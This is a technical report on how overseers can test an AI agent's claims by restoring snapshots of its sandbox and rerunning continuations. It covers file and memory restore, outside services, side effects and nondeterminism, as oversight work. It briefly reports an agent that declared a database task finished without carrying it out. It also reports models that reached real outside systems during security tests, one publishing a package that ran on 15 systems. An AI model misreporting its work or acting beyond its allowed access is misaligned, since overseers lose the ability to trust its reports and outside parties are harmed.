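DeltaBox keeps files in layers. The lower layers are read-only, and all writes go to the top one. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. When the agent next edits a file, the changed parts go into the new layer. To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox brings back its list of layers and adds an empty layer on top. Linux's existing layered file systems can't rearrange layers while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues added this ability. If a file was open before the switch, DeltaBox redirects it when a program next uses it.

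DeltaBox saves memory using fork, a Linux operation that duplicates a running process. Fork is fast because the two copies share their memory until one of them writes to it. At each save, the agent's process forks. One copy stays frozen as a template, and the other continues the work. To restore the saved state, DeltaBox forks the template again. Templates take up memory, so DeltaBox may delete old ones. CRIU writes copies to disk in the background to be used in their place. Fork duplicates only one thread, so if other threads or child processes are running during a save, DeltaBox relies on CRIU's copy of the whole process tree.

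A snapshot's files and memory must come from the same moment. DeltaBox saves them only between actions, when the process is idle and no file is half-written, and it makes the snapshot available only once both are complete. After a restore, the process receives no commands until its files and memory are both in place.

In the researchers' own measurements on SWE-bench searches, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, while the agent was waiting for the model anyway, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore it. E2B took 1072.0 milliseconds to save and 424.7 to restore. Managing state took up 1% or 2% of total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39% to 51% with the other systems. The table gives Dong and colleagues' figures for the main methods; the ranges are their estimates for a class of tools.

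| Method | What a restore brings back | What it leaves out | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Tracked files | Other files, all processes | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Directory copy | Files in the directory | Other files, all processes | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Container commit and restart | The container's files | Processes, shell context | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Directory copy and re-execution | Files, and whatever the actions recreate | Anything that turns out differently | 0.1–10 s for the copy | 14.2 s |
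| Firecracker snapshot | Memory of the whole machine | Disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | Memory and disk | Outside services | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Memory and disk | Outside services | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Managed files and the agent's processes | Operating system, other files, outside services | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less. It runs many branches inside one virtual machine, and its snapshots leave out what the branches share, which includes the operating system's kernel, the program that handles network traffic, and all files outside the managed task repository. This could ruin the test in the lock-file case, because programs often keep lock files in a system directory rather than in the project. DeltaBox would then restore the project but leave the lock file deleted. For the test to work, the service would also have to belong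 to the process tree that DeltaBox saves.

Other designs that store only changes have similar boundaries. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a "branch context" as a basic operating-system function that gives each branch a private view of the files and its own group of processes. The first branch to succeed can commit its changes, and the others disappear. An overseer checking a claim would discard all the branches, including the successful ones.

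### Restored files and old memory

A partial restore can create a state that never existed. Suppose the service in the lock-file case checks for the lock file once a minute and, between checks, keeps in memory whether the resource is busy. When it starts, it removes any old lock. At step 12, the file is on disk and the resource is marked as busy in the service's memory. The agent deletes the file and runs the tests ten seconds later. They fail because the service hasn't checked again yet, and the run ends. Within a minute, the service detects that the file is gone and marks the resource as free.

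The overseer now copies the old files back but leaves the service running. The lock file is on disk again, but the service's memory still lists it as missing. Each rerun acts before the service checks again.

- **Restart:** the service starts afresh, removes the old lock and works. The tests pass, as they would have from the real state at step 12.
- **Placebo:** the agent deletes the file again and runs the tests. They pass, because the service already considered the resource free. From the real state they would have failed.

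The correct comparison is

$$Y(\text{restart})-Y(\text{delete})=1-0=1,$$

but the overseer measures $1-1=0$ and concludes that the restart made no difference. The restart clears the service's memory, so the faulty restore affects only the placebo. Running both from the same restored state doesn't cancel the error.

Dong and colleagues argue that restoring only the files leaves a running process with data in memory that is no longer on disk, and that restoring only the process leaves it working with files that have changed since the state was saved. They reason from how programs use files and don't measure how often such a mismatch changes an agent's result.

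DAPLab built StateFork, an interface that lets the same agent run on different systems for saving and restoring state, and Waypoint, its own such system, which saves files, processes and the terminal session. It then ran one tree-search method with several of these systems on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. As a baseline, taking the best of 20 independent attempts solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. The search did about as well with Docker, which restored only files, and worse with a system that restored files and process memory but not the terminal. With Waypoint, it matched the baseline in under ten minutes and later passed it.

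DAPLab attributes the middle system's poor result to slower saving and to the missing terminal state, which it says confused the agent. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, and DAPLab was testing its own product. Still, saving more of the state didn't automatically improve the outcome. This fits the lock-file example, where old files with a completely fresh service would have been safer than old files with a live one, because the fresh service's state would at least have matched the disk.

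### The agent's context and memory

The agent also has a state, which may be stored outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues note that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two programs that run coding agents, keep their control logic on the host computer. Restoring only the sandbox then leaves the agent with a record of everything that happened after the save. In the lock-file case, that record would still show that deleting the file had failed, and the agent might choose differently at step 13 for that reason alone.

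Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a system that restores local state and also tries to undo changes at remote services. They require the agent's context to agree with the restored environment, because an old history can describe effects that no longer exist. They keep the history and add a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistakes. This is sensible for an agent that is trying to finish a task, but wrong for testing a claim about the original run, because the agent at step 12 didn't have this information. For such a test, the overseer has to remove everything after step 11 from the context, including any summary of it.

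Deleting messages may not be enough to restore the agent's earlier state. If the agent wrote "removing the lock file doesn't help" at step 14 in a notes file outside the sandbox, the note survives the restore. The same applies to long-term memory the agent carries between tasks and to the counter that limits its steps. A simulated customer also has a memory of the conversation. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their errors, lets the simulated user respond afresh to each continuation rather than replay its old answers.

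A new agent with an empty context is no substitute for the original agent with its context restored. Graviet and Shah placed new agents in restored sandboxes without the first agent's context and compared this with fresh attempts at the whole task. With a million tokens for each set of attempts, fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 cases. The method that restored sandboxes solved 6, and in only four of these had the first attempt failed and a new agent in a restored sandbox succeeded. The method did worse partly because the first attempt used up some of the budget and some saved states contained mistakes that the new agents built on. The new agents also had to find out how the project worked. One used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000 over 11. In the database task, the one agent that failed from a full snapshot had access to the database and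 read the remaining instruction, but declared the task finished without carrying it out. These experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. A new agent running on a stronger model might find its way more easily, but it would still not be the agent whose claim the overseer wants to test.

### Verifying a restore

An overseer can use hashes to compare the restored environment with the original. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if any of the data does. When taking the snapshot, the overseer computes a hash from the names, permissions and contents of all relevant files and the contents of any database. After the restore, the same calculation should give the same hash. This checks only the data included in the calculation, so in the example with the old memory, all the file hashes would still match.

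Re-executing recorded actions also tests behaviour. Canale and Soulis repeat every action before the chosen step and accept the restored state only if each observation (the output the agent saw) matches the original byte for byte. This works because nothing in their simulated world varies between runs. In a real container, outputs contain times, process numbers and durations, which differ even after a perfect restore. The overseer can replace such values with a fixed symbol before comparing, but each replacement may hide a real difference. For instance, if the service prints "lock is 40 minutes old", the age could be harmless or the reason the tests fail.

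When the overseer loads a snapshot instead of rebuilding the state, there are no earlier actions to repeat. The recorded actions that came after it can serve instead:

1. Restore the snapshot and compare the hashes.
2. Without using the model, execute the original actions from step 12 onwards and compare their outputs with the log.
3. Discard this copy, restore the snapshot again and use the new copy for the test.

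In the mismatch example, step 12 would look right because deleting a file produces no output. The difference would appear at step 13, where the tests failed in the original run but now pass. The last item in the list is necessary because verification changes the environment.

Dokme and colleagues combine these methods. Before letting the model continue, they restore a fresh copy and check recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes. They left 15 candidate errors out of their benchmark because they couldn't restore them exactly. They also warn that a repeated run can diverge from the original, for instance when a command depends on the network, and they treat results that depend on the divergence as unverified. Similarly, if a restore fails its check, the overseer should report that the claim remains untested.

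Some researchers replay agents' runs without measuring how faithful the replay is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed earlier methods and found one that checks a hash of the recipe for rebuilding a state but gives no measure of how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. Shah's tool for tracing failures reports neither how often replayed actions match nor how live and restored runs compare. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of archived failures by coding agents, treats the selection of usable states as a separate question and doesn't take matching observations as evidence that a repair would work.

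Even a perfect match leaves some doubt, because the actions may never have read the part of the state that matters, such as the lock in the service's memory. The overseer can add a command that does read it, such as one that reports the service's status, provided that someone also ran that command on a copy of the original state. The command can change the state, so the overseer should run it only on the copy that will be discarded. Clocks and random number generators need separate treatment, since they can produce different values after a restore that passes every check.

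### Environments that cannot be saved

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if nobody can save its state at an arbitrary step and load it again, and if actions change the state in place, possibly permanently. In such an environment, the overseer can't return to an earlier state, copy the current one or try two actions from the same point. Their example is SWE-agent working in a Docker container. They studied two ways of improving an agent's choices without restoring a saved state.

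With *one-step lookahead*, the agent proposes $K$ possible actions at each step. A second model, the critic, estimates the success rate $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ of each one, and the agent executes only the action with the highest value:

$$a^*=\underset{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_K\}}{\arg\max}\;Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

With *trajectory selection*, the agent attempts the whole task $N$ times from the beginning, and the critic picks the attempt that looks most successful.

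Both methods raised the agent's success rate on 50 problems from SWE-bench. The agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded in 22.8% of cases by itself, 32.4% with lookahead, 37.6% with the best of ten attempts and 44.1% with both methods. The critic was trained on 80,000 earlier attempts with known results.

The drawback for checking a claim is that nobody executes the rejected action. If the critic gives "restart" a 60% chance and "delete" 30%, it has predicted an answer to the overseer's question from similar cases. The better success rates show that such predictions are useful on average for choosing actions, but not that any particular prediction is right. Trajectory selection does produce real outcomes, but each attempt takes its own path from the start, and the agent may not encounter the same lock file in more than one attempt.

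Re-execution can sometimes help where direct saving fails. The overseer runs the recorded actions in fresh containers and keeps only the copies whose outputs all match the log. If each of the 11 steps before the claim matches with probability $p$, independently of the others, the overseer needs on average $1/p^{11}$ attempts per usable copy. That is 1.2 attempts for $p=0.98$ but almost 12 for $p=0.8$. The remaining copies match the original in everything the agent saw, but may differ in other ways.

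Better tools have also made it possible to save more environments. Dong and colleagues have since connected DeltaBox to SWE-agent, the example from 2025, and Waypoint saves live terminal sessions. DAPLab still lists support for programs with graphical interfaces as future work.

### What one check costs

Suppose the original agent had 30 steps, so that 18 model calls remain after the replacement at step 12. Because results vary, the overseer runs ten continuations after the restart and ten after the original deletion. If $n$ is the number of continuations per action, $R$ the time for a restore, $m$ the number of model calls, $\ell$ the time for each call and $c$ the time for running commands and the checker, the total is

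$$T=2n\,(R+m\ell+c).$$

In the earlier draft of their paper, Dong and colleagues report about 2 seconds per call for a fast model and about 20 for a slower one. With $n=10$ and $m=18$, running the continuations one after another takes about 12 minutes of model calls with the fast model and 2 hours with the slower one. Twenty restores add 0.04 seconds with DeltaBox, 8.5 seconds with E2B and a little under 5 minutes with file copying and re-execution. The restore time is noticeable only when the slowest method is used with the fast model. Running the continuations in parallel takes less time, but the model calls cost the same.

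The bill depends mostly on how much text the model has to read. In Graviet and Shah's database task, successful continuations from a snapshot used 21,000 to 41,000 tokens, which would make 420,000 to 820,000 for twenty. But those agents started with an empty context. The lock-file agent has to read the record of steps 1 to 11 again at every call. If this record has 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per step, one continuation reads

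$$18\cdot 20{,}000+1{,}500\cdot\frac{18\cdot 17}{2}=589{,}500$$

tokens, and twenty read almost 12 million. At an assumed average price of one dollar per million, the check costs about 12 dollars, compared with less than one dollar on Graviet and Shah's figures. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just read, so the actual price could be well below this.

Saving also takes time and memory, because the overseer doesn't know in advance which step the agent will make a claim about. A snapshot at each of 30 steps would delay the original run by about 32 seconds with E2B. DeltaBox hides the delay, but its templates accumulate. Without a limit, memory use in one search grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. The overseer can instead save every few steps and re-execute the actions in between.

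Checking a claim about a command's immediate result requires no model calls, so restoring the state takes most of the time. The number of these claims an overseer can check in an hour therefore depends mainly on whether a restore takes half a second or 14 seconds.

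## Handling side effects and outside services

A restore undoes the agent's actions only inside the saved environment. If the agent sent an e-mail at step 14 and the overseer goes back to step 12, the container and the agent's context no longer have any record of the e-mail, but the recipient still has it. Payments and published files also remain. Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. They usually solve it by holding back output until the system will never need to return to a state from before the output. An overseer can't rely on that, because any step of a finished run may become the start of a test. If the overseer then runs twenty continuations from step 12, each could send the e-mail again.

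A restore can also leave the environment inconsistent with systems outside it. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the overseer restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain.

Agent frameworks don't reliably prevent repeated calls. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five of them continue an interrupted run, using scripts without a language model. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a planned pause but repeated some of it after a crash.

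### Classes of outside call

The right way to handle an outside call depends on what it does to the service. Let $z$ be the service's state before a call $c$, and $c(z)$ its state afterward.

- A *stable read* changes nothing, so $c(z)=z$, and returns the same response whenever the agent makes it. Downloading a fixed version of a package is usually a stable read.
- A *read that changes with time* also leaves the service as it was, but other events change $z$ between the original run and the rerun. Examples are a request for the newest version of a package or for today's exchange rate.
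- A *repeatable write* has no further effect the second time: $c(c(z))=c(z)$. Setting a customer's address is repeatable, while adding 10 euros to the customer's balance is not.
- An *irreversible write* is one for which no available call $u$ gives $u(c(z))=z$. A refund returns the money from a payment but leaves two entries in the account, and perhaps a fee.
- A *single-use credential*, such as a one-time code or an approval for one purchase, works until the service marks it as spent. A restore brings back the agent's copy of the code but doesn't make it valid again.
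- *Exchanges with people or other agents* depend on what the other side remembers. The overseer can restore a second agent if it runs in the same sandbox, but a colleague who has answered a question will remember it.

A repeatable write is safe to repeat only if the request stays the same, and an agent may word its request differently after a restore. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restored agents reworded their requests and duplicated the transaction in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without a restore. Repeating a write also doesn't undo it. If the original run changed the customer's address at step 14, a rerun from step 12 starts with the new address already in place.

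A tool's name doesn't reliably show its class, since a call named "get" may still create a log-in session or use up a quota. For local commands, Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox has an optional setting that treats an action as a write unless every command in it is on a list of known read-only commands. An overseer can similarly treat any unknown call to an outside service as irreversible.

### Blocking the call

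The safest approach is to block all connections from the restored environment to outside systems. The network has to enforce the block, because an agent that is told not to connect may still do so. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, disclosed that the company's models had reached real systems during tests. One model published a package from a misconfigured evaluation, and the package ran on 15 outside systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Before the first rerun, the overseer should try to reach an outside address from inside the restored environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

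Blocking outside services can change the result of the test. Suppose the lock-file agent restarts the service and then tries to download a diagnostic tool. It gets a network error, concludes that the network is the real problem and uses its remaining steps on that. The run fails, but the block, rather than the restart, may have caused the failure.

The overseer can instead stop a continuation at its first blocked call and mark it as untested. If $s$ of $n$ continuations succeed and $m$ stop early, the share that would have succeeded lies between

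$$\frac{s}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+m}{n}.$$

Suppose that of ten continuations after the restart, three succeed, three fail and four are stopped early because the agent needs the network. Between 30% and 70% would then have succeeded. If five of ten continuations after the deletion succeed and five fail, the results don't show which action was better. Leaving out the four stopped runs would give 50% for both actions and suggest that the choice made no difference, but runs in which the agent needs the network may differ from the rest.

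The overseer can delay a call indefinitely instead of refusing it if the call needs no answer. For example, a stand-in mail server can accept the agent's e-mail and store it without ever delivering it. The agent carries on as usual, and the checker can read the stored message. This stops working when the agent waits for a reply or looks for an effect of the message.

### Serving recorded responses

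If the overseer rebuilds step 12 by rerunning the log, the outside calls from steps 1 to 11 must not go out again. Luan and colleagues intercept each of these calls, compare its position and content with the recording, and return the recorded result only if both match. Recordings work well for these earlier steps because the rerun is supposed to make exactly the same requests. From the step under test onwards, calls go out live.

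Luan and colleagues guarantee the reconstruction only if the program behaves deterministically when given the recorded results, and if someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside state. Recorded responses bring the agent back to step 12, but its first live call after that would reach the real service in its present state.

After the replacement action, the recording may not contain the responses the agent needs, because it covers only the requests made in the original run. For example, if the lock-file agent restarts the service, the service may request a new session from a licence server. The original run never made that request, so no recording of that run contains the response.

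Even requests that the agent made in the original run can be hard to match. A tool that returns recorded responses in their original order fails when the agent changes the order of its calls. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing business agents, gives the example of an agent that first looked up a submission and then a policy, but looks up the policy first in the rerun. Both calls only read data, so their order doesn't matter to the task, but the tool returns the submission when the agent asks for the policy.

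Matching by content avoids this. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's run as a log of events and files each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. But any change in the arguments then prevents a match, even if it makes no difference to the service. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* reports that tokens passed as arguments can differ even while the earlier steps are being rebuilt. The replay software can ignore such fields when matching, but if it ignores too many, it will treat different requests as the same.

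*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, points out that the overseer needs a rule for requests without a recording. Bernstein's *Deterministic replay*, the documentation of a tool for running agents, describes two options for calls to the language model. In strict mode, the default, an unrecorded request raises an error. Otherwise, the tool returns an empty value. The same choice arises for outside services, where an empty value is dangerous because the agent may take it as the answer. If the agent searches for open invoices and receives nothing, it may conclude that there are none. An overseer should use strict matching and count the continuation as untested when a request has no recording.

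A recorded response can be wrong in a rerun even when the request matches exactly. Suppose an agent reads its account balance, pays 40 euros and reads the balance again. The recording contains the same request twice, with the responses 500 and 460 euros. Bernstein returns the responses to a repeated request in their recorded order. If the agent doesn't pay in the rerun but still reads the balance twice, it would see 460 euros the second time instead of 500. The tool would report a perfect match, so strict mode wouldn't catch the error.

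### What a fidelity of 1.0 means

agrepl is a command-line tool that records all traffic between an agent and the network, including the language model's responses, and later serves the recordings with the network closed. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, tested it in 250 replays of five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible value.

The 250 replays are evidence that agrepl can store and find responses reliably, which is useful for debugging and for rebuilding steps 1 to 11. They don't test what happens after a replacement action. The project page of agrepl describes a replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". The model's old responses also come from the recording, so the agent repeats its old requests, and each one has a stored answer. The 98.3% reduction in the median time per step doesn't show what happens after a replacement action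 either, since it comes from looking up old answers instead of generating new ones.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of agents' runs, likewise claims identical results only when stored responses replace the live model's. A continuation needs the live model, so agrepl's result doesn't apply to it.

The more outside calls a continuation makes, the less likely recordings are to cover all of it. If it makes $k$ calls, and each independently has a usable recording with probability $q$, the whole continuation is covered with probability $q^k$. For $q=0.9$, this is 59% with five calls and 35% with ten. The fidelity of 1.0 can't be used to estimate $q$, which depends on how far the replacement action takes the agent from its original course. The covered continuations also tend to be those most like the original run, so they aren't a fair sample.

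### Simulating the service

A simulated service computes its response instead of looking it up, so it can answer requests that the original run never made. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* calls such programs test doubles. Each response depends on the call's arguments and the session's simulated state, whatever order the calls come in. In the account example, the service would subtract 40 euros only if the agent paid. The prepared data comes from records of real use with private details removed, and an expert reviews it before testing.

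The simulation has to start from the service's state at step 12, and the overseer has to reset it to that state before every continuation. Otherwise, payments made in the first continuation will still be recorded when the second one starts.

A simulation can answer only from the rules and data it contains. If the agent looks up a customer who exists in the real database but not in the prepared data, the simulation will wrongly reply "customer not found". The agent may then create a duplicate customer, and the checker will count this as the agent's mistake. The simulation should raise an error when its data doesn't cover a request, and reply "not found" only when the real service would. Even then, it may behave less realistically than the real service in other ways.

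### Cloning the service

A clone runs the service's real software on a copy of its data, so nobody has to guess how the service would respond. Guo and colleagues name two databases that support this. Neon can branch a PostgreSQL database without copying it in full, and Dolt lets users branch, merge and revert data much as Git does with files. Each continuation can then write to its own branch.

The database clone has to come from the same moment as the snapshot. If the overseer clones the database a day later, the clone already contains the results of step 12 and everything after it. Guo and colleagues ensure that the timing matches by waiting for running calls to finish and blocking new ones until they have saved both the sandbox and the position in the sequence of remote calls.

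Cloning is usually possible only for services that the overseer's own organisation controls; a bank, for example, won't provide a copy of its systems for a test. A clone can also have side effects. A copied web shop may still use the real mail provider and send customers confirmations for orders that exist only in the test. The overseer therefore has to place the clone inside the same closed network as the agent and handle its outside calls too.

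### Undoing the write

If a service can't be cloned, the overseer may be able to let the agent's write through and reverse it afterwards. Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, does this for databases. Local files and processes go into an ordinary snapshot. Remote calls pass through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service, which wraps each change to the database in three operations:

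1. Save the affected data as it was before the change.
2. Execute the agent's statement.
3. Record which rows the statement affected.

The database carries out either all three or none. The proxy then writes a matching undo action to a log. To return to an earlier point, Planarian stops the sandbox, applies the undo actions from newest to oldest, and restores the local files and processes. It starts with the newest because later changes may depend on earlier ones. If the agent added a customer and then an order for that customer, Planarian has to delete the order before the customer.

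In a test on 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time, and database calls took 1.3 times as long. The test replayed recorded requests, so it measured the overhead of undoing changes, not whether an agent would behave the same way after a rollback.

The prototype supports only SQL statements and rejects any request it can't reverse, which has the same drawback as blocking. It also assumes that no other user changes the data the agent can read. Some traces may remain even after a successful undo. Many databases number new rows with a counter that doesn't go back when someone deletes a row, so the agent would see different order numbers in the next continuation. A database may also send an e-mail automatically whenever someone adds a row, and deleting the row won't recall the e-mail.

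Undoing writes is better suited to repairing an agent's mistake than to testing its claim. Each continuation temporarily changes the live database, and other people or programs may act on the change before Planarian reverses it. Parallel continuations would also be exposed to one another's changes, so Planarian denies a forked sandbox access to any service whose changes it can only undo. The overseer would therefore have to run the continuations one after another.

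### What needs the service's cooperation

Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox keeps network communication working across a restore but does not undo changes made on remote systems. They recommend repeating requests to the language model and operations such as package downloads. For remote operations that change state, such as database writes, they say the sandbox needs outside cooperation, such as delayed outputs, compensating actions or transactions at the service.

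With a transaction, the service treats the agent's changes as provisional until it receives an instruction to keep them. An overseer would always cancel the transaction at the end of the test. This works only if the service offers transactions, and the service may have to lock the affected data until the agent finishes, which could delay other users.

An agent that only has to finish its task can reasonably download a package again. In a test, however, the download might return a newer version, and the runs would then differ in more than the restart. The overseer should therefore keep a copy of the original file and serve it in every rerun.

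### One approval for one laptop

Some information about the original run has to survive a restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorises a payment to supplier R. Later, the agent restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R.

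The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment. If the system relies on that workspace, it may ask the school for approval again, or pay L even though it has already authorised the payment to R.

Write $r$ for the budget reservation, $a$ for the approval, $p_L$ and $p_R$ for the two payments and $s$ for the shipment. The school's rules allow two complete sequences of authorisations,

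$$r\,a\,p_L\,s\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,a\,p_R\,s,$$

and any beginning of either. At the checkpoint, the log contained only $r$, so both suppliers were possible. By the time of the restore, it contains $r\,a\,p_R$. A payment to L would make it $r\,a\,p_R\,p_L$, which is not the beginning of any allowed sequence, so the system has to refuse. When the restored agent asks for approval again, the system reuses the existing authorisation, and the log doesn't grow.

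The system must also identify which calls refer to the same action. The restored agent's request to "approve purchase 42" may repeat the earlier request or concern a new purchase, and the wording doesn't show which. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if those items are linked differently. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through a system that the agent can't alter.

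Keeping the record outside the snapshot also matters when several continuations start from the same state. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, after a person had approved one action. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action. A check that marked the approval as used in shared storage let only one process proceed in all ten repetitions on each of two storage systems.

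An overseer testing a claim has to keep the record of authorisations but hide it from the restored agent, because the agent had paid nobody at the checkpoint. Suppose the agent says that choosing supplier L "would have left money in the budget". The overseer should connect the restored agent to simulated suppliers and a simulated school, both in their state at the checkpoint. The real record stays at the gateway between the sandbox and the outside world. If a call escapes the simulation, the gateway uses the record to block a second payment. This test can settle whether L's recorded price would have fitted the budget, but not whether L would have delivered on time, because the supplier's warehouse was never part of the environment.

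### Choosing a treatment

Suppose the lock-file agent also downloaded version 2.3 of a library at step 9. At step 15, it used a one-time approval code from its manager to pay 40 dollars for a month of an outside testing service. The overseer still wants to know whether restarting the service at step 12 would have helped.

Each kind of call needs to be handled the same way in the restarted runs and the placebo runs. Suppose the placebo's payment is answered from the recording, but the restarted run's payment goes to a simulator because its wording is slightly different. If the simulator rejects a field that the real service accepts, only the restarted runs will fail, and the restart will appear to do harm. The placebo also gives a rough check on the stand-ins. If the original agent reached the payment without trouble but the placebo runs keep getting stuck on network errors, the stand-ins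 have probably changed the agent's behaviour.

The table gives a treatment for each call that might occur in these reruns.

| Call | Class | Treatment in every rerun | Count the continuation as untested if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service or delete the lock file | None, if the effects stay inside the snapshot | Execute the command | The restore failed its check |
| Download version 2.3 of the library again | Stable read | Serve the file saved at step 9 | The saved file is missing or damaged |
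| Install the newest version of another library | Read that changes with time | Find the version that was newest during the original run, fetch it once outside the sandbox and serve that copy | That version is no longer available |
| Set the team's status page to "restarting" | Repeatable write | Use a simulated page in its state at step 12 | The agent needs a function that the simulation lacks |
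| Pay for the testing service | Irreversible write | Use a simulated payment service with the balance from step 12, and keep the real payment in the outside record | The outcome depends on how the real company would have responded |
| Use the manager's approval code | Single-use credential | Supply a substitute code that only the simulated payment service accepts | The agent needs approval for a different purchase |
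| Ask a colleague whether a restart is allowed | Exchange with a person | Return the recorded answer if the agent asks the same question | The colleague never answered that question |

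## Dealing with results that vary between reruns

Two reruns can start from the same restored state with the same action and still end differently. Some of the variation comes from the environment, where programs read the clock or run in a different order, and some from the model, which may produce different words. An overseer who knows the cause can often reduce the variation, but has to repeat the reruns to account for the rest.

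### Locating the variation

The overseer can find which part varies with three short tests. The first tests the environment by restoring the snapshot several times and running the recorded actions as a script, without the model. The second tests the model by sending it the same saved context several times without executing its replies. The third tests the checker by running it repeatedly on copies of one final state.

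| Source of variation | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The script's result depends on how long after the save it runs | Start the clock at the saved time in every rerun |
| Thread order | The script's result depends on the machine's load or number of processor cores | Use a single core, or record and replay the run |
| Random generators in programs | The script's result varies on an idle machine, but not once the seeds are fixed | Fix the seeds and save the generators' positions |
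| Flaky tests | The checker gives different verdicts on the same final state | Repair the test, or run it a fixed number of times |
| Sampling | The model's replies differ widely, and much less at temperature 0 | Seeded sampling, or many reruns |
| Batch-dependent arithmetic | Replies differ at temperature 0, mostly when the server is busy | Deterministic inference |
| Model version | Replies from one day are alike but differ from those of an earlier date | Run both actions in the same period |

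### Clocks, threads and tests

Suppose the service in the lock-file case removes any lock older than an hour when the tests connect to it. At step 12 the lock was 40 minutes old. If the overseer restores the snapshot a day later and the clock shows the present time, the service removes the lock in every rerun. The tests then pass after the restart and after the deletion, so the restart seems to make no difference. To avoid this, the overseer can use a library that intercepts programs' requests for the time and returns a chosen time instead. The clock should start at the saved time and keep running. If it stands still, a program that waits for thirty seconds to pass may wait forever.

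The model's speed can also affect the result, because the environment keeps running while the agent waits for a reply. A service that takes thirty seconds to load will be ready if the model answers in forty seconds, but not if it answers in five. The overseer can pause the environment during each model call, then advance its clock by the time such a call took in the original run.

Thread order is harder to control. Threads are parts of a program that run side by side, and the result can depend on which one reaches shared data first. Record-and-replay debuggers, such as rr for Linux, record what a program receives from the operating system and the order in which its threads run, then reproduce both. Shah applies the same principle to agents by recording every unpredictable input, including the model's replies, and rerunning everything else. Like recorded responses from outside services, a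 recording of the original run can't be used to continue the run after a replacement action, but the overseer can record each continuation. If one of ten continuations ends differently from the others, replaying it in the debugger can show whether thread order caused the difference.

Some programs use random numbers where a user wouldn't expect them. Python, for instance, arranges sets of strings differently each time it starts, unless a setting fixes the seed. A script that loops over a set of file names may therefore process them in a different order on each rerun.

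A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. If a flaky test rejects one in ten correct final states, regardless of what the agent did, the measured difference between two actions shrinks to 90% of its true size. A flaky test can also create a difference that doesn't exist. For example, a test with a tight time limit may fail more often after a restart because the service is still slow. Repeating a failed test until it passes is a poor remedy, since a faulty program that passes one time in three has a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The overseer should run the test the same number of times on every final state and apply one rule to the results.

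If a language model judges the outcome, its verdicts vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, had a model judge the same finished runs three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for runs by GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for runs by Kimi 2.6. Repeating the agents' runs as well gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the judge's share of the variation was clearly not negligible.

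### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. As $T$ approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets almost all of it, and a setting of 0 normally means the software always picks that token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeating a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 almost always produced a new text. At 0, about 24% of outputs were distinct for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models.

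Rerunning at temperature 0 reduces the variation, but it also changes the agent's behavior. Suppose that after a restart, the agent at its original temperature has a 60% chance of reinstalling packages and failing, and a 40% chance of reading the log and succeeding. At temperature 0, it may reinstall the packages every time, and the overseer would then measure a success rate of 0% instead of 40%. The reruns should therefore use the original temperature.

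Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature to 0, or ignore the setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, had to omit the setting for models that reject a temperature of 0. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed this by sending the model the same prompt twice at temperature 0 and getting the same answer with two different derivations.

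### Arithmetic that depends on other requests

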